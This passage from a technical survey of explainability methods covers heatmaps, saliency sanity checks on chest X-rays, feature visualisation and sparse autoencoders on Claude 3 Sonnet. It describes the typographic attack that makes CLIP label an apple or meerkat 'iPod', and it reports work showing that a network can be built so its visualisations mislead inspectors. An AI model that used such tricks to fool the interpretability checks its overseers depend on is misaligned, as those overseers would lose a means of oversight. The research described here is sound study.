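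Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which reads a heatmap directly from these grids. Let fₖ(p) be the activity of detector k at position p. CAM needs a network that adds up each detector's activity over the whole image and then computes the class score as a weighted sum:

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p)

The weight wₖ connects detector k to the class. Since both steps are sums, their order makes no difference, and the score can also be written as

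S = Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

Each cell of the heatmap M contains the exact contribution of its position to the score. For example, if two detectors have weights 2 and −1, and their activities at some position are 3 and 1, that position contributes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

Most networks of the time did not have this structure. After the convolutional layers, they had layers that mixed all positions together. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added the summing step (*global average pooling*) and trained the new networks on 1.3 million photographs. They report that accuracy usually fell by 1–2%, which is true if a network gets five guesses at the category. With one guess, the error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% in VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% in GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% in AlexNet. Adding two layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

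Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild anything. An ordinary network has no single weight between a detector and a class, but its gradients can supply a substitute:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂fₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p))

Z is the number of positions, so αₖ is the average rate at which the class score rises with the activity of detector k. L is the heatmap. The ReLU removes positions that count against the class, which often belong to another object in the picture.

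In a network with Zhou and colleagues' summing step, each extra unit of activity in detector k adds exactly wₖ to the score, so the gradient is wₖ at every position, and so is the average. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map as CAM on those networks, apart from the negative regions. Both methods use the same formula, but CAM belongs to architecture modification because someone has to build the weights into the network, whereas Grad-CAM calculates them for an existing network.

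Grad-CAM also locates objects about as well as CAM. In a contest that required naming the object in a photograph and drawing a box around it, Grad-CAM on VGGnet failed 56.5% of the time with one guess, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

However, Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGGnet has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A small lung nodule could fit inside one cell. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the output of *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the plain gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. The combination, guided Grad-CAM, produces images sharp enough to show details such as a cat's stripes and whiskers.

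Guided backpropagation had already given cause for concern, because its maps for "cat" and "dog" looked almost the same in a photograph containing both animals.

### Integrated gradients

Grad-CAM's weights are still gradients at a single point, so they too can shrink towards zero where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way from there to the actual image x:

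IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the model's output and xᵢ is the value of feature i, here a pixel. The number t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image, and at t = 0.5 every pixel is halfway between its baseline and actual values. The integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. Multiplying it by the pixel's total change in value gives the pixel's attribution.

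In the one-input network above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

This agreement is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called *completeness*, which means that the attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

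Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9 and a black image 0.1, the attributions should add up to 0.8. The computed sum is approximate because a computer can only average the gradient over a limited number of steps between the two images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

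Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the features. Other routes from the baseline to the image divide the same total differently. So do Shapley values, a perturbation method that averages over the orders in which features can be added. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight route because it is the only one that always gives equal attributions to two features that play the same role in the model and have the same values.

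With integrated gradients, a black baseline can understate evidence on X-rays. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for images because it represents an absence of content. But the method multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline, so any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline plays down part of the evidence for a pneumothorax, in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall.

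*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output score among the nodes of the previous layer, then divides each node's share in the same way until every pixel has a share. Instead of gradients, it uses larger, discrete steps, which are less likely to get stuck where the output is flat.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. This is a flaw if an attribution should describe only how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly so if it should reflect the network's internal computation, since two networks can reach the same output by different steps.

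### Do the heatmaps agree with radiologists?

On chest X-rays, researchers usually judge a heatmap by whether it covers the area a radiologist would mark. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings. As a human benchmark, they measured how well other radiologists agreed with the reference outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but all fell well short of the radiologists. Grad-CAM's shortfall was greatest for findings that were small or complicated in shape, as one would expect from its coarse grid.

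Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods more broadly. They used 10,675 X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax and 14,863 with boxes around signs of pneumonia. Their overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a map covers more of the marked area and less of anything else.

| What marks the area | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
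|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average area for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to mark the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

In the most damaging comparison, shown in the third row, Arun and colleagues averaged all the radiologists' marks and used that average as the "heatmap" for every patient, without looking at the patient's X-ray. Only XRAI, which extends integrated gradients from single pixels to regions, did better than the average. The other seven did no better on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia.

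The comparison in the last row is less fair to the heatmaps because the marking networks learned from outlines and boxes, while the classifiers learned only from diagnoses. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed heatmaps to locate abnormalities, but they point out that clinical researchers use them that way anyway. They recommend training a network specifically for that purpose instead.

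None of these scores measures faithfulness. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so a classifier can learn to recognise the tube instead of the air. A faithful heatmap of that classifier would highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the radiologist's outline, so the heatmap could get a low score even though it correctly shows what the classifier used. A classifier can also learn to detect pneumonia from indirect signs. Portable X-ray machines are often used for patients in hospital beds, who are more likely to have pneumonia, and traces of the machine can appear anywhere in the image.

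Low overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline can result from a bad heatmap or from a classifier that uses the wrong evidence, and the overlap score can't distinguish the two. A heatmap can also match the outline without being faithful to the classifier, for example if the method highlights whatever stands out in the lungs.

More recent medical studies often report good agreement between heatmaps and the areas clinicians expect. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a new chest X-ray classifier. They judged that 95% matched the expected area at least partly, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. But all 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review does not show how the maps look when the network is wrong. The reviewers also found that nine of the maps visibly highlighted an artefact, and these are probably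 the most useful in the set for finding flaws in the classifier.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports stronger results on CT scans. The highlighted areas had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images. Overlap here is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so the figure is not comparable with Arun and colleagues' scores. Three radiologists read the scans first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster.

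The heatmaps may well have helped, but the radiologists were also seeing each scan for the second time. A fair test would have given some of them the heatmaps first, or compared the second reading with another second reading done without heatmaps. Arun and colleagues mention an earlier study in which heatmaps gave clinicians no benefit beyond the model's prediction.

### Do they stay the same when the network is retrained?

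Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice from different random starting weights and compared the two networks' heatmaps for the same X-rays on a scale where 1 means identical. On pneumothorax, XRAI was the most repeatable method at 0.64 and SmoothGrad the least at 0.18. Two marking networks tested the same way scored 0.98. When the two classifiers had different architectures, XRAI fell to 0.49 and the plain gradient scored 0.17.

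The results were better on pneumonia, where XRAI reached 0.84 and slightly exceeded the marking networks. SmoothGrad was again the worst, at 0.27.

Two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of an X-ray, and their heatmaps should then differ, so poor repeatability does not prove that the maps are unfaithful. It is still a practical problem, because if a hospital retrains its classifier and the heatmaps change, a radiologist cannot tell from the maps whether the classifier now uses different evidence.

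### Randomising the network

A more direct check on faithfulness is to damage the network and see whether the heatmap changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned was left. In the other, they trained a new network on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such a network can memorise the labels, but it can't learn any real connection between images and categories.

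If a heatmap looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are shuffled can't show how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without a trained model. Outlines look convincing because the object in a photograph usually has the clearest ones. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation.

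*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified during the backward pass produce different heatmaps when the model's weights are randomised. Guided backpropagation is not one of these methods, because it modifies the gradients.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the network's top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions almost immediately, so by one measure the map had changed completely. But the outline of a bird remained visible after several more layers were randomised, because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which copies the image's structure onto the map. Someone who looked only at where the map was bright could mistake the output of a randomised network for a sensible explanation.

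Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on chest X-rays and got quite different verdicts.

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | pass | fail | pass |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | pass | pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | fail | fail |

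The disagreement comes partly from how a pass is defined. Arun and colleagues required the map from the random network to resemble the original less than the maps of two different X-rays resemble each other. A speckled gradient map may have so little in common with any other map that its similarity score can hardly drop further. The plain gradient's failure on pneumothorax may therefore be due more to the measure than to the method.

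XRAI's maps overlapped best with radiologists' marks on both sets of X-rays, but XRAI failed on both because its maps remained too similar after the network had lost everything it learned. Someone choosing a method by overlap alone would have picked XRAI despite this failure.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the weight test because of the images used. If an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, the right heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, since nothing else is there. A network with random weights also responds to the digit for the same reason. The two maps are then similar because of the image, so their similarity is not evidence about the method. Many standard test photographs have the same weakness because they show one object in the centre.

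Their remedy is to consider every task for which someone might have trained a network on the picture, and to average the change in the map:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [H(x; Mₜ) − H(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

H is the heatmap for picture x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random one. P(t | x) is the probability that the picture comes from task t. If Λ is zero, the method doesn't respond to training. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case with only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

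Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random and only the espresso once it was trained. The plain gradient did the same, so this version of the test does not show that either method is better.

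These experiments refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But on ordinary pictures, its maps for trained and random networks still look alike, so a user who sees a plausible map of a single centred object can't tell from it whether the network has learned anything.

Passing the weight test is also little evidence that a heatmap method is good. A program that returned new random noise each time would pass easily, because its maps would never match. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

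Researchers still use the test, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each image patch contributes. Because the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong patches.

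Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, made subtle changes to the X-rays rather than to the network. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. In a commercial prototype, the alterations reduced the AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap. (AUROC measures how well a model's scores separate patients who have a finding from those who don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A doctor who relied on the heatmaps would have had no sign that the prototype had become less accurate.

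### Which models the methods can explain

Besides access to the weights, these methods need a model whose output changes gradually with its input, as a neural network's does almost everywhere. A decision tree's output instead stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero at nearly every point.

Gradient-based heatmaps take little computation. The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, and Grad-CAM's backward pass only has to reach the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for each integration step. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, whose output changes less smoothly than that of an image classifier.

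The formulas for the plain gradient and integrated gradients work unchanged on transformers. For text, the features are the lists of numbers that represent the words, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero baseline. They applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer required, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Grad-CAM is harder to transfer because it was designed for the detector grids of a convolutional network. An image transformer divides the picture into patches and passes information between them, so the activity at one patch may partly reflect the content of another.

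HiT avoids this difficulty through its architecture, and *MedicalPatchNet* takes a similar approach to chest X-rays, using a classifier that produces its own patch-by-patch explanations. Its AUROC was 0.907 across ten findings, compared with 0.908 for a standard network, and 0.902 across all fourteen findings in the data, compared with 0.911. It returns to CAM's strategy of building the map into the network, but loses less accuracy than Zhou and colleagues' networks did.

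### A location without a reason

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would show only which parts of the image the output is sensitive to. If the lower right lung is highlighted for "pneumonia", the classifier may be responding to fluid, to the edge of a rib or to a wire on the patient's chest crossing that area. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this limit in their own Grad-CAM maps, which could locate the cat in a photograph but did not make clear why the network had called it a tiger cat rather than another kind.

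Finer heatmaps narrow down what a network might be detecting but can still leave several possibilities. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them. This suggests that the network relies on the boundary, but it could be detecting a change in colour, a sharp line or a particular curve. They also note that their method doesn't cover interactions between features or the logic that the network applies to them. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might count a shadow as a sign of disease only if the heart is also enlarged, but a heatmap that highlights both areas would not show this dependence.

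Knowing where to look can still be very useful. When Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, they found that several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The attributions did not explain why, but the researchers found the cause by inspecting the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

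## Node visualisation: what single units in vision and language networks respond to

Researchers can study a network's nodes to find out which pattern the network responds to, and not only where that pattern appears. They choose one node and look for the inputs that give it a high output, or *activation*. A node that is active only for fur would suggest that the network uses fur to tell pictures apart. Unlike a heatmap, this finding would not be tied to one picture.

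Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare the approach to a method in neuroscience, in which researchers study a brain cell by finding the stimuli that make it fire most strongly. With an artificial network, they can use gradients to create such a stimulus from scratch. The technique has two names, *activation maximisation* and *feature visualisation*. (The "feature" in the second name is a pattern that a node responds to, not a single pixel.)

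### Creating a picture for one node

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the technique to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Researchers usually treat each of its pattern detectors as a single node and average the detector's activations over the image. They then look for the image x* that solves

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

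a(x) is the node's activation for image x, and "argmax" means the image that maximises the expression in brackets. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ is the penalty's weight.

The search starts from random noise. A forward pass gives the node's activation, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the bracketed expression with respect to every pixel. The program changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the expression and repeats the process. A heatmap uses a similar gradient to colour an existing picture, whereas here the gradient changes the picture.

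Suppose an image has two pixels and the node's activation is 3x₁ − 2x₂. At (0.5, 0.5) the activation is 0.5 and its gradient is (3, −2). Adding 0.1 times the gradient gives the image (0.8, 0.3), which raises the activation to 1.8. Let the penalty be (x₁ − x₂)², with λ = 1. It doesn't change the first step, because the pixels start out equal. At the new image it reduces the gradient to (2, −1), so the pixels move apart more slowly on the next step.

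Unless the image is constrained, optimising it to activate a node strongly produces fine-grained noise with no recognisable content. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise but also weakens real edges. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step allows only patterns that survive these changes to build up. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but it is then unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

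For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also adjusted the strength of coarse and fine patterns instead of separate pixels, which reduced the noise further. These measures serve the same purpose as λR(x), although they don't appear in the formula.

### Why not just look at photographs?

It is much simpler to run the network on a large collection of photographs and display the ones that activate a node most than to generate a picture from noise. Olah and colleagues object that photographs mix the cause of an activation with whatever usually accompanies it. If a node's top photographs all show dogs' faces, it could be responding to the eyes, the fur or the entire face. A picture generated from noise should contain only what raises the activation.

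A single synthetic picture can mislead too. The picture generated for one GoogLeNet node showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, but they all had a furry texture. Photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, supported the interpretation that the node responds to furry texture.

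The varied pictures for another node showed cats, foxes and car bodies. No short description covers all three, and Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single nodes may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

### Do the pictures help people predict a node's behaviour?

Someone who understands a node should be able to predict which new images will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants saw either synthetic images or photographs as references for a node, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

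The photographs, intended as a simple baseline, helped more than the synthetic pictures. Participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it. Photographs were more useful even for nodes that Olah and colleagues had chosen as easy to interpret.

This task somewhat favours photographs, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. It also doesn't test the main argument for synthetic pictures, which is that they isolate causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a node and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible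 and the other as little as possible. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to pick the copy that activated the node more.

| Task (guessing gives 50%) | No reference pictures | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with one reference picture | not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered patches | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

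On the patch task, synthetic pictures had no clear advantage, and neither kind of picture helped much. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right 63% of the time, without any reference pictures. Two of the researchers, who knew exactly how the test worked, did only slightly better than the online participants. Because the patches had a fixed size and shape, the task could not detect a more precise understanding, but the results don't support the idea that synthetic pictures are better at revealing causes.

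Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger and more accurate networks have clearer nodes. They repeated the first task on 767 nodes from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from 1 million images to 400 million. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on every network. No newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs were slightly harder. Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs in every network where the study compared the two.

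Even the 80% accuracy overstates how well people understand the nodes, because the two images in each question were the ones that activated the node most and least in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by using less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference pictures were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. People therefore learn about a node's extremes from the reference pictures, but rather little about its behaviour on most images.

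Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a further reason for caution in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They used its output nodes, because each stands for a known category, and compared the activity that a synthetic "crocodile" picture caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by real photographs. In many of these layers, the activity caused by crocodile photographs was no more similar to that caused by the synthetic crocodile than to that caused by photographs of flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network. A synthetic picture can therefore produce the same high output as a photograph through different activity in earlier layers.

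Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its synthetic pictures misleading while hardly changing how it classifies ordinary photographs.

### The apple that CLIP took for an iPod

Despite these problems, studies of single nodes have explained errors that a heatmap could only locate. One involved CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching captions to pictures. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note with the word "iPod". A heatmap would probably have highlighted the note, but it would not have shown why the model treated a written word like the object it names.

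Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the nodes in the image-processing half of CLIP using synthetic pictures, the photographs that activated each node most, and images of English words. One node responds to photographs of spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". A comparable node in GoogLeNet detects people's faces but hardly responds to drawings or text.

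In CLIP, a word and the thing it names can activate the same node, so the node's activation does not show which of them is in the picture. OpenAI reports that one node responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", and that forcing it to fire makes CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

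Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with suggesting such attacks. Their study of its nodes offered an explanation of why the attacks work. The error also depends on the captions CLIP has to choose from, and is much less common when they are better worded.

Goh and colleagues also looked beyond extreme examples. For a node that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images that activated it to widely varying degrees. More than 90% of the images in the highest range were related to Trump, while images of associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker activations. This kind of study takes more work than collecting the top images, but it partly answers the criticism that extreme examples are a poor guide to a node's ordinary behaviour.

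In a sample of 50 nodes from one layer, Goh and colleagues could interpret 76%. Another 18%, like the node for cats, foxes and cars, responded to several unrelated things. Some concepts had no node. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco node and suspected the information was spread over many nodes.

### Why one node responds to unrelated things

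The usual explanation for why one node responds to several unrelated concepts is *superposition*, in which a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a characteristic combination of activations across a layer. A layer with 1,000 nodes can then represent many more than 1,000 concepts, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Concepts interfere with each other only a little when their directions are nearly perpendicular.

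In an invented example, a layer of two nodes represents three concepts: "cat" as (1, 0), "car" as (0, 1) and "bridge" as (0.6, 0.8). The first node is active for both cats and bridges, although the two are unrelated. If the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the input could contain a bridge, or a weak sign of a cat and a stronger sign of a car. When most concepts are absent from most inputs, the bridge is the better guess.

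A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) automates this kind of guess. It is a small network trained to reproduce another model's activations from a large set of new units, only a few of which may be active at once. Papers usually call these units "features". Another common name, *latents*, avoids confusion with input features such as pixels and words.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version. Let x be the list of activations that the model produces for one token. The activity of latent i is

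fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. Each latent also has a direction dᵢ, and the SAE reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant list b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these weights, directions and constants to minimise the loss

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, with weight λ. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of each direction, because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without using fewer latents.

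In the example, "0.6 cat + 0.8 car" and "1 bridge" both reconstruct (0.6, 0.8) perfectly. All three directions have length 1, so the penalty is 1.4λ for the first description and λ for the second, and training favours the second. Researchers don't have to supply the three concepts beforehand, but they still have to work out what each latent means by looking at the inputs that activate it.

### Thirty-four million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

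By 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked on small language models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic then trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all took the activations at the model's middle layer as input. Fewer than 300 latents were active for an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

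Many of the latents have clear meanings. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, even though the SAE was trained only on text. San Francisco, which had no node of its own in CLIP, has a latent in the smallest SAE. That latent splits into two in the middle-sized SAE and into eleven narrower latents in the largest.

To check that these examples were not just chance finds, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random nodes. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each and used it to predict the activations on new text. The predictions were considerably better for the latents. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any node in the earlier layers, so the SAE's latents were not simply copies of existing nodes.

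The approach has serious limits:

- About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.
- Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.
- A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably need an SAE with about a billion working latents before it had one of its own. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every latent in every layer would take more computing power than training Sonnet itself.

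There is also no known correct set of latents to check an SAE against. The loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations from a few latents, not whether people can understand those latents or whether the model uses the concepts they represent. Splitting makes the latents harder to judge, since one San Francisco latent and eleven narrower ones can both be reasonable descriptions of the same activations.

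### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done badly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in messages to a language model. The team compared them with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a model's raw activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of message absent from the training data. A single SAE latent did much worse. A combination of about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of message but was less reliable than the probe on new ones. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

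If the latents were the concepts a model actually uses, a small group of them should have captured harmful intent at least as well as a probe. They did not, which is evidence that SAEs miss or distort some of what the activations contain. The latents may still be meaningful, and the DeepMind team still saw some use for them in exploring what a model has learned.

Kenny Peng and colleagues developed that point in a reply the same year, arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. A probe, unlike an SAE, requires someone to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it, and that decision can be wrong. Templeton and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the network represented "current player's piece" and "other player's piece"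 instead.

Templeton and colleagues had also compared latents with probes, but they built each probe from only one or a few examples. They could not interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them, and most failed to change Sonnet's behaviour in the intended way. The two results are compatible because DeepMind's probes had far more labelled examples. A probe is the better choice when there are plenty of examples of a known concept, while SAEs are more attractive when examples are scarce or nobody knows which concept matters.

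Neither result shows that latents match the steps of a model's computation. The version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* released in May 2026 still acknowledges that its set of latents is incomplete and that there is no rigorous way to check their faithfulness. In late 2026, researchers therefore have better reason to use SAEs to generate hypotheses than to rely on them to catch a harmful request. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks avoid part of the problem but require much more computation.

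### What activates a node and what the node does

The pictures or texts that activate a node show only what it responds to. Its effect on the output depends on its outgoing connections. Geirhos and colleagues found that between 2% and 4% of the nodes in three standard image networks were never active for any picture in the training set. They then made synthetic pictures for some of these nodes, and the pictures looked as rich as those for active nodes. Someone who saw only the synthetic pictures could easily conclude that the network used those patterns to classify photographs.

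The inputs a node responds to can give the wrong idea of its function. Geirhos and colleagues recall a neuroscience study in which units seemed to detect edges, judging by the inputs they responded to. The units' outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface curved outwards or inwards.

Researchers can test a node's or latent's effect by changing its value while the model runs. One latent in Sonnet responds to errors in computer code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its highest observed value, Sonnet predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted that code with a bug would give the same result as working code. These results are good evidence that the latent affects how Sonnet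 handles errors, but both values are well outside its normal range, so the results can't show how much it contributes on an ordinary input.

Templeton and colleagues set a latent to zero during an ordinary run and measured how the prediction changed. In one test, Sonnet had to continue a text in which John says he wants to be alone and which ends with "John feels". Two latents, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, most increased the probability of "sad" over "happy". Ranking the latents by average activation was less useful. Excluding those that responded to the start of the text, the latent for wanting to be alone still came first, but the next two responded only to the "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone".

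Testing every active latent this way takes a separate forward pass for each latent at each position. A gradient estimates the same effects with less compute, and in these tests the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects. Later work with transcoders and attribution graphs uses related methods to trace effects from layer to layer.

The difference matters most when a latent has an alarming name. When someone asks Sonnet about itself, one of the strongly active latents is for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding that the model has malicious goals. The latent might be active because Sonnet is about to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

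## Input perturbation: explaining why a loan was refused

A rejected loan applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and whether different facts would have led to approval. The applicant cannot inspect the lender's model and would learn little from its gradients or nodes, but anyone who can run the model can investigate both questions by changing the application and observing the output. This works on any type of model, including the large collections of decision trees that are common in lending and have no useful gradient.

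### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. When Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered a Pomeranian's face with a grey square, the classifier's probability for "Pomeranian" fell sharply. On a loan application, the equivalent is to replace one entry at a time, for example by setting the number of missed payments to zero. The attribution of feature i is then

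f(x) − f(x with feature i removed)

Occlusion fails when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who is behind on card payments or on a mortgage, and an applicant is behind on both. Removing either set of arrears leaves the refusal in place, because the other is still enough to cause it. Occlusion therefore gives both features an attribution of zero, although the arrears are the only reason for the refusal.

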